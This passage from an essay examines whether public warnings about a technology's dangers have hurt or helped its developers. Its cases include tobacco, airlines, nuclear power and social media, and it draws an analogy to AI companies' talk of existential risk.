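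### Industries that kept quiet

In December 1953, after scientists linked smoking to cancer, the heads of several American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York. According to Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, they decided to call for more evidence instead of fighting the findings directly, and "more research is needed" became their motto. They had reason to worry, because Americans bought fewer cigarettes in 1953 and again in 1954.

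However, companies that seemed to offer protection profited from the same fear. Filter cigarettes had about 1% of the American market in 1950 and about half of it by 1960. When Reader's Digest reported in 1957 that the Kent brand's filter let through less tar than others, Kent's sales multiplied. Kent is the clearest case among these industries of a warning enriching a company that made the dangerous product. The company gained because smokers switched brands, as the responsible-guardian argument predicts, and this didn't require anyone to think that cigarettes were powerful.

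Airlines avoided the subject of danger. The historian Richard Popp found that by the 1930s they had unwritten rules against showing mountains, night flights, large bodies of water or maintenance work in advertisements, as Gioino (2026) reports in *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson*. Any of these might make a reader think of a crash. Gioino argues that even the word "safety" has this effect. During the 1980s Pan Am advertised its security while terrorists were threatening transatlantic flights, and in December 1988 a bomb destroyed one of its planes over Lockerbie, Scotland, killing 270 people.

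Pan Am went out of business three years after the bombing, but it had been losing money for years, and such an attack would have ruined any airline's reputation for security. Popp's unwritten rules are better evidence, because many competing companies followed them for a long time. However, the rules only show what airlines believed would hurt sales, and those beliefs may have been wrong.

After the Three Mile Island accident in Pennsylvania in March 1979, Hill and Schneeweis (1983) found that shares in electricity companies with nuclear plants did worse than shares in those without. Jeleskovic and Wan also cite research on how the accident affected the extra return that lenders wanted from electricity companies as a whole. After the Fukushima disaster in Japan in 2011, Germany shut eight of its seventeen reactors within months. Kayser-Bril writes that the nuclear industry always played down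 the risk of such catastrophes. It had good reason to, although accidents do not account for all its troubles. American utilities had stopped ordering reactors before Three Mile Island.

An accident is also much worse news than a warning, because it shows that a machine has failed, whereas a warning may describe what the machine could do if it worked. The danger of nuclear weapons lies mainly in their working as intended. In the same month as the meeting at the Plaza Hotel, President Eisenhower told the United Nations that America's atomic bombs were more than 25 times as powerful as the first ones, and then proposed spreading nuclear technology for medicine, farming and electricity. Governments spent heavily on civilian reactors in the following years. Fear of the bomb may have helped to convince people that nuclear energy could also power their homes, though the speech promoted that use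 directly as well.

### When danger might sell

A warning can make a product look powerful only if the danger grows with the product's usefulness. In the costly cases, the danger was a defect, like the fires in Newport's imaginary Ford trucks. But a platform that manipulates people more effectively is a better place to advertise, and a machine that can copy itself would be cheaper to produce.

Warnings are also more likely to reduce sales when customers can protect themselves by not buying. Smokers can quit and nervous travellers can take the train, so talk of danger drives customers away. Advertisers have no such reason to leave Facebook, because the people being manipulated are its users. Employers who buy emotion recognition software use it on job applicants rather than on themselves. Extinction by AI would kill the customers too, but a company would be no safer if it cancelled its subscription.

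A third condition is that buyers can't easily check how well the product works. Smokers know what a cigarette does for them, but an advertiser can't be sure what an advertisement did, and an employer can't directly observe an applicant's mind. Advertisers and employers may therefore be influenced by a critic who assumes the product is powerful.

| Technology and danger | Does the danger grow with usefulness? | Does refusing to buy protect the buyer? | What happened to developers |
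|---|---|---|---|
| Social media: manipulation | Yes | No, since users bear the harm | Facebook's shares fell in the scandal and recovered in two months |
| Human genome: discrimination | Yes | Partly | Public money continued, with up to 5% for ethics |
| Nanotechnology: grey goo | Yes | No | Public money grew, but the programme came before the widest alarm |
| Emotion recognition: misuse | Yes, if it works | Yes, but others bear most of the harm | Some bans and a withdrawal; no good sales evidence |
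| Cigarettes: cancer | No | Yes | Sales fell, and filter brands gained |
| Airlines: crashes | No | Yes | They kept danger out of advertisements |
| Nuclear power: accidents | No | Only partly | Shares fell and some governments closed plants |

The cases at the bottom of the table fit the conditions best, since the danger did not grow with the technology's usefulness and was bad for business. In the cases at the top, the danger did grow with usefulness, but no warning demonstrably raised the developers' value. The conditions may therefore be necessary for danger to raise that value, but not sufficient.

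Seven cases are also far too few to establish a rule, especially when the person looking for it already knows how they turned out. Suppose warnings had helped in some of the seven industries and hurt in the others, and a historian tried to explain the pattern with an unrelated yes-or-no trait. If each industry's answer were as random as a coin toss, the trait would match the results perfectly, in one direction or the other, one time in 64. A historian who considered 40 such traits would have a 47% chance of finding at least one perfect match.

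Writers also choose their cases for a purpose. Vinsel looked for critics who repeated hype, while Kayser-Bril wanted industries that behaved differently from AI companies. Technologies that frightened people briefly and then failed are easy to forget, but they would be the best evidence that fear doesn't attract lasting investment. For a fairer test, researchers could list every technology that newspapers described as a catastrophic danger in, say, the 1980s, pair each with a similar technology that nobody had warned about, and only then look up which ones had attracted more money.
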